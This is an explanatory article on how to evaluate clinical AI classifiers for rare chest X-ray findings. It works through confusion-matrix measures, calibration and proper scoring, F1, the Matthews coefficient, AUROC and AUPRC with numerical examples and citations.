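# Measuring clinical AI classifiers on rare findings: Brier score, calibration, AUROC, AUPRC, F1 and net benefit

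## Scores, thresholds and what a rare finding changes

A clinical classifier is a computer program that takes data about a patient, such as an X-ray image or blood results, and outputs a number that should be higher for patients who have a particular condition than for those who do not. Hospitals use such programs to move suspicious scans up a reading queue or to help choose between treatments. Researchers test a classifier on patients whose diagnoses they already know, then summarize how well its outputs match those diagnoses with a few performance measures. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) review 32 measures for yes-or-no outcomes alone, and note that recommendations sometimes differ between the medical, statistical and machine learning literatures. The choice matters because two measures can rank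 the same two classifiers in opposite orders.

Much of the disagreement concerns rare conditions, and many conditions on chest X-rays are rare. Among the emergency-department patients in *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, 0.38% had a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), 1.28% a fracture and 2.55% a lung nodule. A finding is something a radiologist looks for on the X-ray. Cases with the finding are called positives and the rest negatives. Prevalence is the share of positives in a given population or dataset.

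### From a score to a flag

A classifier's score is the number it outputs. Some scores are probabilities, or are treated as probabilities, while others only rank cases. AI-Rad Companion, a chest X-ray program from Siemens Healthineers, gives each finding a confidence score from 1 to 10, and the manufacturer has set it to display only findings that score 6 or more. Niehoff, Kalaitzidis and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*, ran it on X-rays of 499 patients, 10 of whom (2%) had a pneumothorax. Only three of the ten cases that scored 10 for pneumothorax had one. With so few cases, that 30% is a rough figure, but it is far below the near certainty that a doctor might well read into a score of 10 out of 10.

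A score read as the probability of the finding is a predicted risk. The patient's true risk can't be observed. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) compares each patient to a coin with its own bias, which is the true risk. Doctors see only how the coin lands. One can still check predicted risks across many patients. If they are right, about 2 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 2% will have the finding.

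To act on a predicted risk, someone has to pick a decision threshold, and the program flags every case at or above it. Lowering the threshold catches more positives but also flags more negatives. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* compares several thresholds for a single X-ray program. For pneumothorax, lowering the threshold from 0.191 to 0.079 raised the share of inpatient cases caught from 76% to 96%. Among outpatients, the same change cut the share of healthy patients left unflagged from 95.4% to 74.4%.

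### One classifier at two thresholds

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 chest X-rays, 200 have the finding, a prevalence of 2%. One classifier reads them all at two settings, A with a low threshold and B with a higher one. At each setting, every X-ray falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it has the finding and whether the classifier flags it. The table of these four counts is the confusion matrix.

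| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (has the finding, flagged) | 180 | 120 |
| False negatives (has the finding, not flagged) | 20 | 80 |
| False positives (lacks the finding, flagged) | 980 | 98 |
| True negatives (lacks the finding, not flagged) | 8,820 | 9,702 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 99% |
| Positive predictive value | 15.5% | 55.0% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.8% | 99.2% |

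Sensitivity, which machine learning researchers call recall, is the share of positives that the program flags (180 of 200 at A). Specificity is the share of negatives that it leaves unflagged (8,820 of 9,800). The positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged cases that are positive, and the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged cases that are negative.

At A the program flags 180 + 980 = 1,160 X-rays, of which 180 (15.5%) have the finding. That surprises people who have just heard "90% sensitive and 90% specific". The percentage is low because negatives outnumber positives 49 to 1, so a 10% error rate among 9,800 negatives produces far more flags than a 90% success rate among 200 positives. Moving from A to B removes a third of the true positives and nine tenths of the false positives, leaving 120 true flags out of 218, or 55%.

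Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer for any prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

This calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. Before the reading, the odds that an X-ray has the finding are 1 to 49. A flag multiplies those odds by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 0.90 / 0.10 = 9 at A and 0.60 / 0.01 = 60 at B. The odds after a flag are 9 to 49 at A (9 in 58, or 15.5%) and 60 to 49 at B (60 in 109, or 55%).

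Setting A closely resembles a real evaluation by Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. They ran a commercial program in the background at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester and set its operating point by choosing which of its 124 detectable abnormalities should trigger a flag. The most specific of their three configurations had a sensitivity of 90.8% and a specificity of 90.0% for lung cancer. They assumed that 1% of the 13,802 X-rays referred by general practitioners showed a detectable cancer. On that assumption, the program would have flagged 125 cancers and 1,365 X-rays without cancer, a positive predictive value of 8.4%. The prevalence is half that of the running example, and the predictive value is roughly half as well. The sensitivity is probably too high, since it comes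 from a separate group of cancer patients whose original X-ray reports had already described an abnormality. One of the authors also works for the program's maker.

A low positive predictive value can result from the choice of threshold as well as from rarity. Settings A and B have the same prevalence, but one has more than three times the predictive value of the other. *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* reports positive predictive values of 8.3% for tuberculosis and 10.6% for lung cavities and describes them as a direct consequence of low prevalence, but its discussion also acknowledges that the thresholds accept extra false positives in order to miss fewer findings.

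Rarity has the opposite effect on the negative predictive value, which is high almost regardless of what the program does. A program that never flagged anyone would reach 98% on the 10,000 X-rays. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, includes a real example. In a sample of 346 chest X-rays with four pneumothoraces, an AI found three of the four and had a negative predictive value of 99.7%, compared with 98.8% for flagging nobody.

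Van Calster and colleagues favour the predictive values over sensitivity and specificity for practical use, because a doctor with a flagged X-ray knows about the flag but does not yet know the outcome. Sensitivity and specificity take the outcome as given. Researchers like them because in theory they do not change with prevalence and so allow comparisons between hospitals. As *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* points out, that holds only if the presence of the finding is the one thing that affects the program's output. If one hospital's patients have larger, more obvious pneumothoraces than another's, sensitivity will differ between the two hospitals.

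### Five questions about a classifier

Van Calster and colleagues sort their 32 measures by which of five questions each one addresses. They kept this scheme in the version published in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*.

- Discrimination is about ranking, that is, whether positives get higher scores than negatives, and AUROC is the usual measure of it.
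- Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the finding occurs.
- Overall error is the distance between the predicted risks and the actual outcomes, coded 1 and 0, for which the Brier score is the common choice.
- Classification is about how many cases fall on the correct side of a chosen threshold, and F1 and balanced accuracy both summarise this.
- Clinical utility is about whether acting on the flags leads to better decisions, once one has weighed the harm of each kind of error, and net benefit is the usual measure.

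The first three questions need no threshold. Settings A and B use the same scores from the same classifier, so they have the same discrimination, calibration and overall error, and differ only on the last two questions. A classifier can also rank patients well and still give useless probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the ranking unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for surgery.

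*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) uses a different scheme with only three categories: calibration, discrimination and overall performance. It includes value to a decision maker under overall performance.

### Proper measures

Ideally, a classifier that gets the risks right would score best on every measure. A measure is proper if no predictions can have a better expected score than the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. For an error score S, where lower is better, Dimitriadis and colleagues write the condition for being proper as E[S(p, Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)] for every possible prediction x. Here Y is the outcome, 1 or 0, p is the true probability that it is 1, and E is the average over chance.

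Mean absolute error, the average gap between prediction and outcome, fails this test. Suppose each of the 10,000 patients has a true risk of exactly 2%, and 200 turn out to have the finding. A classifier that gives everyone 2% has every risk right. It is off by 0.98 on each of the 200 positives and by 0.02 on each of the 9,800 negatives, for a total of 196 + 196 = 392. A classifier that gives everyone 0% is off by 1 on each positive and by nothing on the negatives, for a total of 200. By absolute error, the second classifier is nearly twice as good, even though it gives every patient no chance of having the finding. The Brier score squares each gap before averaging. The squared gaps total 196 for the first classifier and 200 for the second, so the first scores better.

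Absolute error has this problem in general. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) gives the expected absolute error as p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x, where p is the true risk and x is the prediction. For a fixed p, this is a straight line in x, so the error is lowest at one end of the range unless p is exactly one half. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) derives the same result: the best prediction is 0 for any true risk below 50% and 1 for any true risk above it. When a finding is rare, nearly every patient's true risk is below 50%, so the best prediction for nearly every patient is 0.

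A measure can also be proper without being strictly proper. One example is the share of cases that a classifier puts on the wrong side of a 50% threshold. For a patient whose true risk is 2%, predictions of 0%, 2% and 49% all score equally well. Brehmer and Gneiting defend this measure against bloggers who had called it improper, but agree that it has serious limitations. Van Calster and colleagues call such measures "semi-proper".

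Sensitivity alone is an improper measure because giving every patient a predicted risk of 1 raises it to 100%. Specificity has the same problem with a predicted risk of 0. Van Calster and colleagues still accept the two as descriptive measures if they are reported together. A proper measure is not necessarily useful in the clinic, either. Hoessly's paper on the Brier score notes that a clinician might find outputs close to 0 or 1 easiest to work with, whereas the quality of a probability depends on how close it is to the true risk.

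### Rare is one thing, costly to miss is another

Van Calster and colleagues argue that how serious an error is depends on the decision the classifier supports. Prevalence describes the population, so they reject the common argument that a finding is worse to miss because it is rare. Their case study illustrates this with a common condition. Of 894 women with an ovarian tumour, 434 (49%) had a malignant one, yet the recommended threshold for advanced surgery is a predicted risk of only 10%.

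A threshold of that kind reflects a judgement about how many false positives are acceptable for each true positive. Among ten women who each have a true risk of 10%, one on average has cancer and nine do not. A clinician who considers surgery only just worthwhile at that risk therefore accepts nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. This ratio is the exchange rate, and for a threshold t it equals (1 − t) / t. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40% for the same ovarian cancer decision, so their exchange rates ranged from 19 false positives per true positive down to 1.5.

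Prevalence affects how many false positives come with each additional true positive. Moving from setting B to setting A adds 60 true positives and 882 false positives, or about 15 false positives for each additional true positive. At a prevalence of 20%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the ratio would be 1.2. Whether 15 is too many depends on what happens to flagged patients, which these counts don't measure.

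Bramley and colleagues in Manchester faced this choice and, with help from clinicians, chose a more sensitive configuration over one that resembles setting A. In their modelled counts, it finds 132 cancers instead of 125 but produces 2,855 false positives instead of 1,365, which is more than 200 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. That may be reasonable if a false alarm only means that a radiologist reads an X-ray without cancer ahead of its turn, but it would be unacceptable if the flag sent patients to surgery.

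## Accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and the Matthews coefficient

Researchers often choose between settings such as A and B, or between classifiers, by computing one number from the confusion matrix and picking the option with the higher score. Every such number implies an exchange rate between false positives and false negatives, which papers seldom state. On the 10,000 X-rays, accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and the Matthews coefficient do not all favor the same setting.

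| Measure | Formula | Setting A | Setting B | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / n | 0.900 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 0.900 | 0.795 | 0.500 |
| Youden index | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.800 | 0.590 | 0 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.265 | 0.574 | 0 |
| Matthews coefficient | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.350 | 0.566 | undefined |

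Here TP, FP, TN and FN are the counts of true and false positives and negatives, and n is the number of cases. The Youden index equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the two always rank classifiers in the same order. A ranks first on both, and B ranks first on the other three measures. A produces 14.7 more false positives than B for each extra true positive, so A ranks first on a measure only when one extra true positive raises the score by more than 14.7 extra false positives lower it.

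### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of cases that the classifier gets right, and every error lowers it by the same amount. If the predicted risks are correct, flagging a patient with risk p is right with probability p, and not flagging is right with probability 1 − p, so accuracy is highest when the program flags everyone above 50%. At that threshold, one false positive offsets one true positive. A has more false positives than true positives, so its accuracy is lower than that of a program that never flags anyone.

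In *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, Ferrer (2022) treats accuracy as a special case of expected cost, which is the average cost per case, given a cost for each kind of error. If both kinds of error cost 1, the expected cost is 1 minus accuracy. Ferrer then divides the expected cost by that of the best program that ignores its input. On the X-rays, that program flags nobody and makes 200 errors. Setting A makes 1,000 errors, for a ratio of 5, and setting B makes 178, for a ratio of 0.89. If the ratio is above 1, a hospital would do better to switch the classifier off, provided that a missed finding is no worse than a false alarm.

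Accuracy remains popular. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at the two conferences without a medical focus, with a share above 50%, while authors at the health conference favoured AUROC. Flores and colleagues point out that, in prostate cancer screening, using accuracy implies that erectile dysfunction is half as bad as death.

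### Balanced accuracy and the Youden index

Balanced accuracy is the average of the proportion of positives and the proportion of negatives classified correctly, so a program that flags nobody scores 0.5. With 200 positives and 9,800 negatives, each true positive adds 1/400 to the score and each false positive subtracts 1/19,600, so one true positive offsets 49 false positives. Flagging a patient with risk p raises the expected score if p/400 is greater than (1 − p)/19,600, which happens when p is above 2%. In general, the best threshold equals the prevalence, and one true positive offsets as many false positives as there are negatives per positive.

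The Youden index gives equal weight to the false-positive and false-negative rates. It gives equal weight to the errors themselves only at a prevalence of 50%. On the X-rays, one percentage point is 2 patients among the positives but 98 among the negatives. Many people believe that the index always weighs the two errors equally, a mistake that Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, traces to Youden's original 1950 paper. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* repeats it, describing the index as implicitly giving equal weight to false positives and false negatives.

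A rate of 49 to 1 may still suit a reading queue, and Smits defends the index for screening, where a positive result leads only to a doctor's visit. But nobody chose that rate, which follows from the prevalence. Lung cancer is more prevalent in men than in women, so an oncologist who used this index to set a separate threshold for each sex would be treating a missed cancer as worse in a woman. Smits finds it hard to imagine a doctor who thinks that way, and objects to using the index by default, though not to every use of it.

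Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?*, go further. They argue that the value of a correct or incorrect decision must not depend on how common each class is, and conclude that balanced accuracy ranks some classifiers wrongly in every classification problem. That seems too strong for a single test set. With 200 positives and 9,800 negatives, balanced accuracy counts a miss exactly 49 times as heavily as a false positive, so anyone who agrees with that weighting can use it safely. Their objection has force when the measure is used at a second hospital, where a different prevalence changes the weighting without anyone choosing it.

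### F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. At A, F1 is only 0.265 despite the 90% sensitivity, because positive predictive value is 15.5%. The measure became popular in information retrieval, the study of search engines, where the positives are relevant documents and the number of irrelevant documents correctly left out matters little. The formula therefore does not include true negatives. Adding a million normal X-rays that the program correctly leaves unflagged would raise accuracy but would not change F1.

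Van Calster and colleagues call F1's omission of true negatives an important flaw in a measure meant to support clinical decisions. On a fixed test set, the omission matters less than it sounds, because the number of true negatives is 9,800 minus the number of false positives, which F1 includes. Net benefit also leaves true negatives out of its formula. But the omission makes F1 depend on which class is called positive. If "no finding" becomes the positive class at setting A, the 8,820 true negatives become true positives and F1 rises from 0.265 to 0.946, although every X-ray keeps the same flag. Some papers average the two versions, which gives 0.61 here. Readers therefore need to know which of the three versions a paper reports.

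The exchange rate is harder to see than in the earlier measures. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that, with calibrated predicted risks, F1 peaks at a threshold equal to half the best F1 the classifier can reach. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) gets the same result by setting the derivative of F1 to zero. A shorter route starts by rewriting the formula:

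F1 = 2 × true positives / (number of positives + number flagged)

Flagging one more patient with risk p adds 2p on average to the numerator of F1 and exactly 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 if 2p is larger than the current F1. To maximize F1, the program should therefore flag patients from highest risk to lowest until p falls to half of F1.

Setting B reaches an F1 of 0.574. If the risks are calibrated, the best threshold for F1 is half the highest achievable F1, so on the X-rays it is at least 28.7%, and at most 50% because F1 cannot exceed 1. At that threshold, the most false alarms one would accept to find one more positive is between 1 and 2.5, compared with 49 when the threshold is chosen by balanced accuracy.

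The rate also depends on how good the classifier is, which is very odd for a rate meant to reflect harm to patients. A classifier whose best F1 is 0.3 has an optimal threshold of 15% and accepts 5.7 false positives per true positive. If its best F1 rises to 0.8, the rate drops to 1.5. Whether a patient is flagged also depends on the other patients in the batch. Lipton and colleagues describe a case with a 10% chance of being positive. The rule flags it if it has the highest risk in its batch, but not if it is in a large batch where all the others have a 50% chance, because the threshold there is about one third.

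They also found that when a classifier has learned nothing and gives everyone the prevalence as a predicted risk, flagging everybody maximises its expected F1. On the X-rays, that gives an F1 of 0.039, against 0 for flagging nobody. This matters in practice when a program detects many findings and its developers tune each threshold to raise the average F1. Lipton and colleagues studied a system that assigned 26,853 subject labels to medical articles, and found that if the system lost the information it needed to recognise a rare label, tuning made it assign that label frequently.

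Researchers who care more about misses sometimes use F-beta, which multiplies the weight of false negatives by β²:

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / [(1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP]

With β = 2, the score is 0.459 at A and 0.589 at B, so B still scores higher. A scores higher only when β exceeds about 2.9. Choosing β does not set a constant exchange rate between false positives and false negatives, because the best threshold is now Fβ / (1 + β²), which still depends on the quality of the classifier.

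Ferrer shows that one minus Fβ is an expected cost, which weights a miss β² times as heavily as a false positive, divided by a quantity that grows with the number of flags. If two classifiers have the same expected cost, the one that flags more cases therefore gets the better score, whether or not the flags are right. In one of Ferrer's examples, three classifiers each make 90 errors on 1,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. F1 is 0.69 if all the errors are false positives, 0.55 if half of them are, and 0.18 if all are misses. A doctor may well prefer that order, but Ferrer argues that the doctor should then assign a higher cost to misses explicitly.

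### The Matthews coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the ordinary correlation between flags and outcomes when both are coded 0 or 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and flagging patients by coin toss scores 0 on average. If a program flags nobody, the formula gives 0/0, which *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) proposes to count as 0.

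They recommend MCC because it is high only when the classifier gets most of the positives and most of the negatives right, and because swapping the positive and negative labels leaves it unchanged. Their main example is a group of 100 patients, 91 of them sick. The classifier finds 90 of the sick patients but also flags all nine healthy ones. Accuracy is 0.90 and F1 is 0.95, but MCC is −0.03, which correctly suggests that the classifier cannot tell the groups apart. The US Food and Drug Administration used MCC as the main measure in two large projects on the quality of genetic data. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, later argued for MCC over balanced accuracy and two other measures, and Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, argued for it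 over AUROC.

The argument against F1 is weaker for a rare finding, because the example only works when positives are the majority. Chicco and Jurman also give two examples in which about a tenth of the patients are sick. F1 is 0.17 and MCC is −0.19 in the first, and F1 is 0.29 and MCC is 0.31 in the second, so both measures give a poor classifier a poor score. The two measures also agree on settings A and B.

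Ferrer rewrites MCC as the Youden index multiplied by a factor that depends on the share of cases flagged:

MCC = Youden index × √[prevalence × (1 − prevalence) / (share flagged × (1 − share flagged))]

This explains why setting A scores higher than setting B on the Youden index but lower on MCC. Setting A flags 11.6% of the X-rays, which makes the factor 0.44 and the MCC 0.80 × 0.44 = 0.35. Setting B flags 2.2%, close to the true prevalence, and its factor is 0.96. The factor is smallest when a program flags half of all cases, even if half of all cases are positive. On a balanced set of 1,000 cases, a classifier that makes 125 false positives and 125 false negatives has an MCC of 0.50, while one that makes 250 errors of a single kind, either false positives or false negatives, has an MCC of 0.58. Ferrer sees no reason to score the second classifier higher.

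MCC has no explicit weighting of false positives against missed cases, so people can report it without knowing or justifying the weighting it implies. That weighting also varies between settings. By the formula, one more true positive offsets 2.6 more false positives at setting B, close to the 2.5 for F1. At setting A, it offsets 11.7, compared with 6.6 for F1. If MCC peaked at B, the corresponding risk threshold would be about 28%.

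The real data in the 2020 paper show why that matters. Chicco and Jurman trained five classifiers to recognise colon cancer from gene activity in 62 tissue samples, 40 of them cancerous. A method called k-nearest neighbours had the best F1 (0.87), with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 52%. Gradient boosting had the best MCC (0.55), with 85% and 69%. They prefer gradient boosting and say that F1 hides the weakness of its rival. But among 100 such patients, gradient boosting would miss about 4.5 more cancers and avoid about 6 false alarms. It is the better choice only for someone who thinks a missed cancer is less than 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. (Each test set held only about a dozen samples, so the rates themselves are rough.)

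Dyrland and colleagues give a starker example with two equally common types of tumour that need different treatments. One classifier beats the other on accuracy (0.75 to 0.62), F1 (0.77 to 0.59) and MCC (0.51 to 0.24). But it more often makes the one mistake that kills the patient immediately, and with the life expectancies they assign to each outcome, its patients live seven months less on average than the other classifier's.

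Roughly guessing the harm of each type of error appears to work better than ignoring it, which weakens the obvious defence of MCC, that the harm is often unknown. Dyrland and colleagues simulated a million pairs of classifiers and drew random values for each outcome. Accuracy put 8.7% of the pairs in the wrong order, and the other standard measures, including MCC and F1, did worse. Guessed values that were typically off by a tenth of the full scale put only 4% in the wrong order. The simulation favours accuracy, because values drawn this way make both types of error equally bad on average, and few of the simulated datasets had a prevalence near 2%. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) also advises against F-beta and MCC, and recommends an expected cost with weights that suit the task.

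### Why a fixed clinical threshold makes these measures improper

Each of these measures is highest at its own threshold. If clinicians have already set a different threshold for medical reasons, a classifier can score higher with wrong risk estimates than with correct ones.

Suppose the clinicians accept up to 19 false positives per true positive, which means a threshold of 5%. Among the 10,000 patients, 1,000 have a true risk of 10%, and 100 of those have the finding. A classifier that correctly outputs 10% for this group flags all 1,000 and makes 900 errors. One that wrongly outputs 4% flags none and makes 100 errors, so its accuracy is eight percentage points higher, even though the clinicians would accept up to 1,900 false positives to find those 100 patients. Understating the risk in this way also raises F1 whenever F1 is already above 0.2. Balanced accuracy can improve when risk is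 overstated. A patient with a true risk of 3% should not be flagged at a 5% threshold, but 3% is above the prevalence, so outputting 6% raises the expected balanced accuracy.

Van Calster and colleagues demonstrate the problem with 2,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 patients each. The prevalence is 30.4%, the clinical threshold is 10%, and they know every patient's true risk because they generated the data. They compare the true risks with several distorted versions. One version doubles each patient's log-odds and then subtracts 1, so the model predicts fewer than half as many events as occur.

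| Measure at a 10% threshold | True risks | Distorted risks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.408 | 0.708 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.567 | 0.675 |
| F1 | 0.500 | 0.551 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.190 | 0.338 |

The distorted model reports 10% for a patient whose true risk is about 35%. Flagging patients at a reported 10% therefore means flagging them at a true risk of about 35%, which happens to raise all four scores. Net benefit, which uses the clinical threshold to weight false positives against true positives, falls from 0.231 to 0.161.

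Van Calster and colleagues add that some of the measures become semi-proper at a particular threshold, which is 0.5 for accuracy and the prevalence for balanced accuracy, the Youden index and F1. For F1, the match with prevalence looks like a coincidence of their simulation. The best F1 there was about 0.56, and the best threshold for F1 is half of that, 0.28, which is close to the prevalence of 0.304. On the X-rays, the prevalence is 2% but the best threshold for F1 is at least 28.7%.

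### The default cutoff of 0.5

Much software converts a score to a yes or no at a threshold of 0.5 by default. If the scores are calibrated, using this threshold amounts to counting a false positive as equally bad as a miss. When the finding is rare, the program may also never flag anyone.

A calibrated classifier could sort the 10,000 patients into two groups, giving 500 of them a risk of 30% and the other 9,500 a risk of about 0.5%. The finding is present in 150 of the first group and 50 of the second. This sorting is useful, since 5% of the patients account for 75% of the positives. At a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags nobody, so its sensitivity and F1 are 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5, but its accuracy is 98%. At a threshold of 0.1, sensitivity rises to 75%, F1 to 0.43 and balanced accuracy to 0.86, while accuracy falls to 96%. Someone who saw only the results at 0.5 might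 conclude that the classifier had learned nothing and retrain it, when it only needed a lower threshold. Both thresholds of the pneumothorax program described earlier were below 0.2.

A cutoff of 0.5 does not maximize F1 unless the classifier is perfect. In the simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, using the true risks as predictions gave an F1 of 0.437 at a cutoff of 0.5 and 0.563 at a cutoff of 0.304. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) reports a similar gap on 100,000 artificial cases with a rare positive class. Without threshold adjustment, the best F1 of any classifier was 58.0%. Adjusting the thresholds raised two of the methods to 67.5%, the highest value possible on those data.

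F1 at a fixed threshold can also rank a classifier with wrong risks above one with correct risks. Suppose a second classifier sorts the 10,000 patients into the same two groups but doubles every risk, reporting 60% for the 500 patients whose true risk is 30%. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags those 500 patients and gets an F1 of 0.43, while the classifier with the correct risks flags no one and gets 0.

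## AUROC and AUPRC

Accuracy, F1 and the Matthews coefficient all require a threshold, while AUROC and AUPRC depend only on how a classifier ranks the cases. Both are areas under curves traced by lowering the threshold from the highest score to the lowest. They often conflict when positives are rare, and researchers have argued for about twenty years over which to trust.

### Two curves from one ranking

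The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) at every threshold. It starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is so high that the program flags no X-rays. As the threshold drops past one case at a time, each positive moves the curve up and each negative moves it right. The 10,000 X-rays include 200 positives and 9,800 negatives, so a step up is 1/200 and a step right is 1/9,800. The curve passes through setting B at (0.01, 0.60) and setting A at (0.10, 0.90), and ends at (1, 1), where the program flags every X-ray.

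Each negative moves the curve one step to the right and adds a thin column to the area under it. The column's height is the share of positives that score higher than that negative. Adding up the columns gives the share of all positive-negative pairs in which the positive has the higher score, with ties counting as half. AUROC is therefore the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative. It is 0.5 for random scores at any prevalence. The X-rays form 200 × 9,800 = 1.96 million pairs. If the classifier gave only three different scores (one for the X-rays it flags at B, one for those it adds at A, and one for the rest), its AUROC would be 0.926.

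The precision-recall curve uses the same sweep but plots positive predictive value (precision) against sensitivity (recall). Setting B has a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.55, while setting A has a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.155. At the right-hand end of the curve, where everyone is flagged, precision is only 0.02.

The usual estimate of the area is average precision. For each positive, take the precision among all cases ranked at or above it, then average over the positives:

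Average precision = (1/P) × Σ (i / rᵢ)

Here P is the number of positives and rᵢ is the rank of the i-th positive from the top. When cases share a score, each positive among them is given the precision calculated after including the whole group, so the three-score classifier gets 0.6 × 0.550 + 0.3 × 0.155 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.379.

Joining the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines overestimates the area under it. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives the correct rule, which is to interpolate the counts of true and false positives and then compute precision from them. The point halfway between B and A has 150 true positives and 539 false positives, so its precision is 21.8%, whereas a straight line would put it at 35%.

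The chance level of AUPRC equals the prevalence. If the scores carry no information, the flagged cases are a random sample at every threshold, so at a prevalence of 2%, on average 2% of them are positive. The precision-recall curve is then a flat line at 0.02, with an area of 0.02 under it. Average precision is somewhat higher in small samples, because a positive ranked near the top by luck raises it considerably. With 2 positives among 100 patients, its mean over random rankings is 0.06. An AUPRC of 0.379 is about 19 times the chance level of 0.02, though it may look poor beside an AUROC of 0.926. AUPRC is hard to interpret without the prevalence, because the same classifier would score higher where the finding is more common.

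### Two models in opposite order

Suppose two models rank the same 100 patients, two of whom have the finding.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the two positives | 1st and 50th | 10th and 11th |
| Correctly ordered pairs, out of 196 | 98 + 50 = 148 | 89 + 89 = 178 |
| AUROC | 0.755 | 0.908 |
| Average precision | (1/1 + 2/50) / 2 = 0.520 | (1/10 + 2/11) / 2 = 0.141 |

D has a much higher AUROC, while C's average precision is almost four times D's, and both results are correct. A clinic that can follow up only one patient should use C, which ranks a positive first, but one that can follow up 11 should use D, which ranks both positives in its top 11.

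When there is no fixed limit, the choice between C and D depends on how many false positives are acceptable for each additional true positive, which neither AUROC nor AUPRC takes into account. Choosing D's top 11 patients over C's top patient adds one true positive and nine false positives. D is therefore better if more than nine false positives are acceptable for one more true positive, which means a decision threshold below 10%, and C is better at higher thresholds.

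With so few positives, average precision is also sensitive to small changes in ranking. If C's top-ranked patient swapped places with the healthy patient ranked second, average precision would fall from 0.52 to 0.27, while AUROC would fall only from 0.755 to 0.750.

### The case for AUPRC when positives are rare

Saito and Rehmsmeier make the best-known case for precision-recall plots. They simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC, 0.8, but the one that ranks more of its positives at the very top has a higher AUPRC. They also describe a point on the other classifier's ROC curve where it finds 500 of 1,000 positives at a false-positive rate of 16%. With 1,000 negatives, that means 160 false positives and a precision of about 75%. With 10,000 negatives, there are 1,600 false positives and precision drops to about 25%, although the ROC curve is unchanged.

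Their real data come from programs that search genomes for the genes of microRNAs, short molecules that help regulate other genes. One test set had 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, a prevalence of 0.8%. RNAmicro had the best AUROC on this set (0.886, against 0.772 for MiRFinder), but MiRFinder had about twice its AUPRC (0.106 against 0.054). AUPRC is probably the more useful measure for a biologist who can test only a few candidates in the laboratory.

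Ozenne, Subtil and Maucort-Boulch (2015) make the medical version of the argument, that AUROC looks too optimistic, in *The precision: recall curve overcame the optimism of the receiver operating characteristic curve*. They simulated a diagnostic biomarker at 1% prevalence and found that AUROC could exceed 0.9 while the positive predictive value and AUPRC were both below 0.2. AUPRC also correlated more strongly with the positive predictive value (0.995) than AUROC did (0.724). This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because AUPRC is itself an average of positive predictive values.

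Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, used records of 17,018 COVID-19 inpatients to predict who would need kidney replacement therapy, which 9.5% received. AUROC was 0.927, but precision was only 53% and recall 36%. They conclude that AUROC is insufficient for imbalanced outcomes. But precision and recall depend on the chosen threshold, and these figures imply that the model flagged only about 6% of patients, fewer than received the therapy. A lower threshold would have raised recall without changing the model.

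A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that most flagged cases will have the finding, so a paper should also report the positive predictive value at the threshold it proposes. This limitation doesn't imply that AUPRC is better for choosing between two classifiers, which is a separate and disputed claim.

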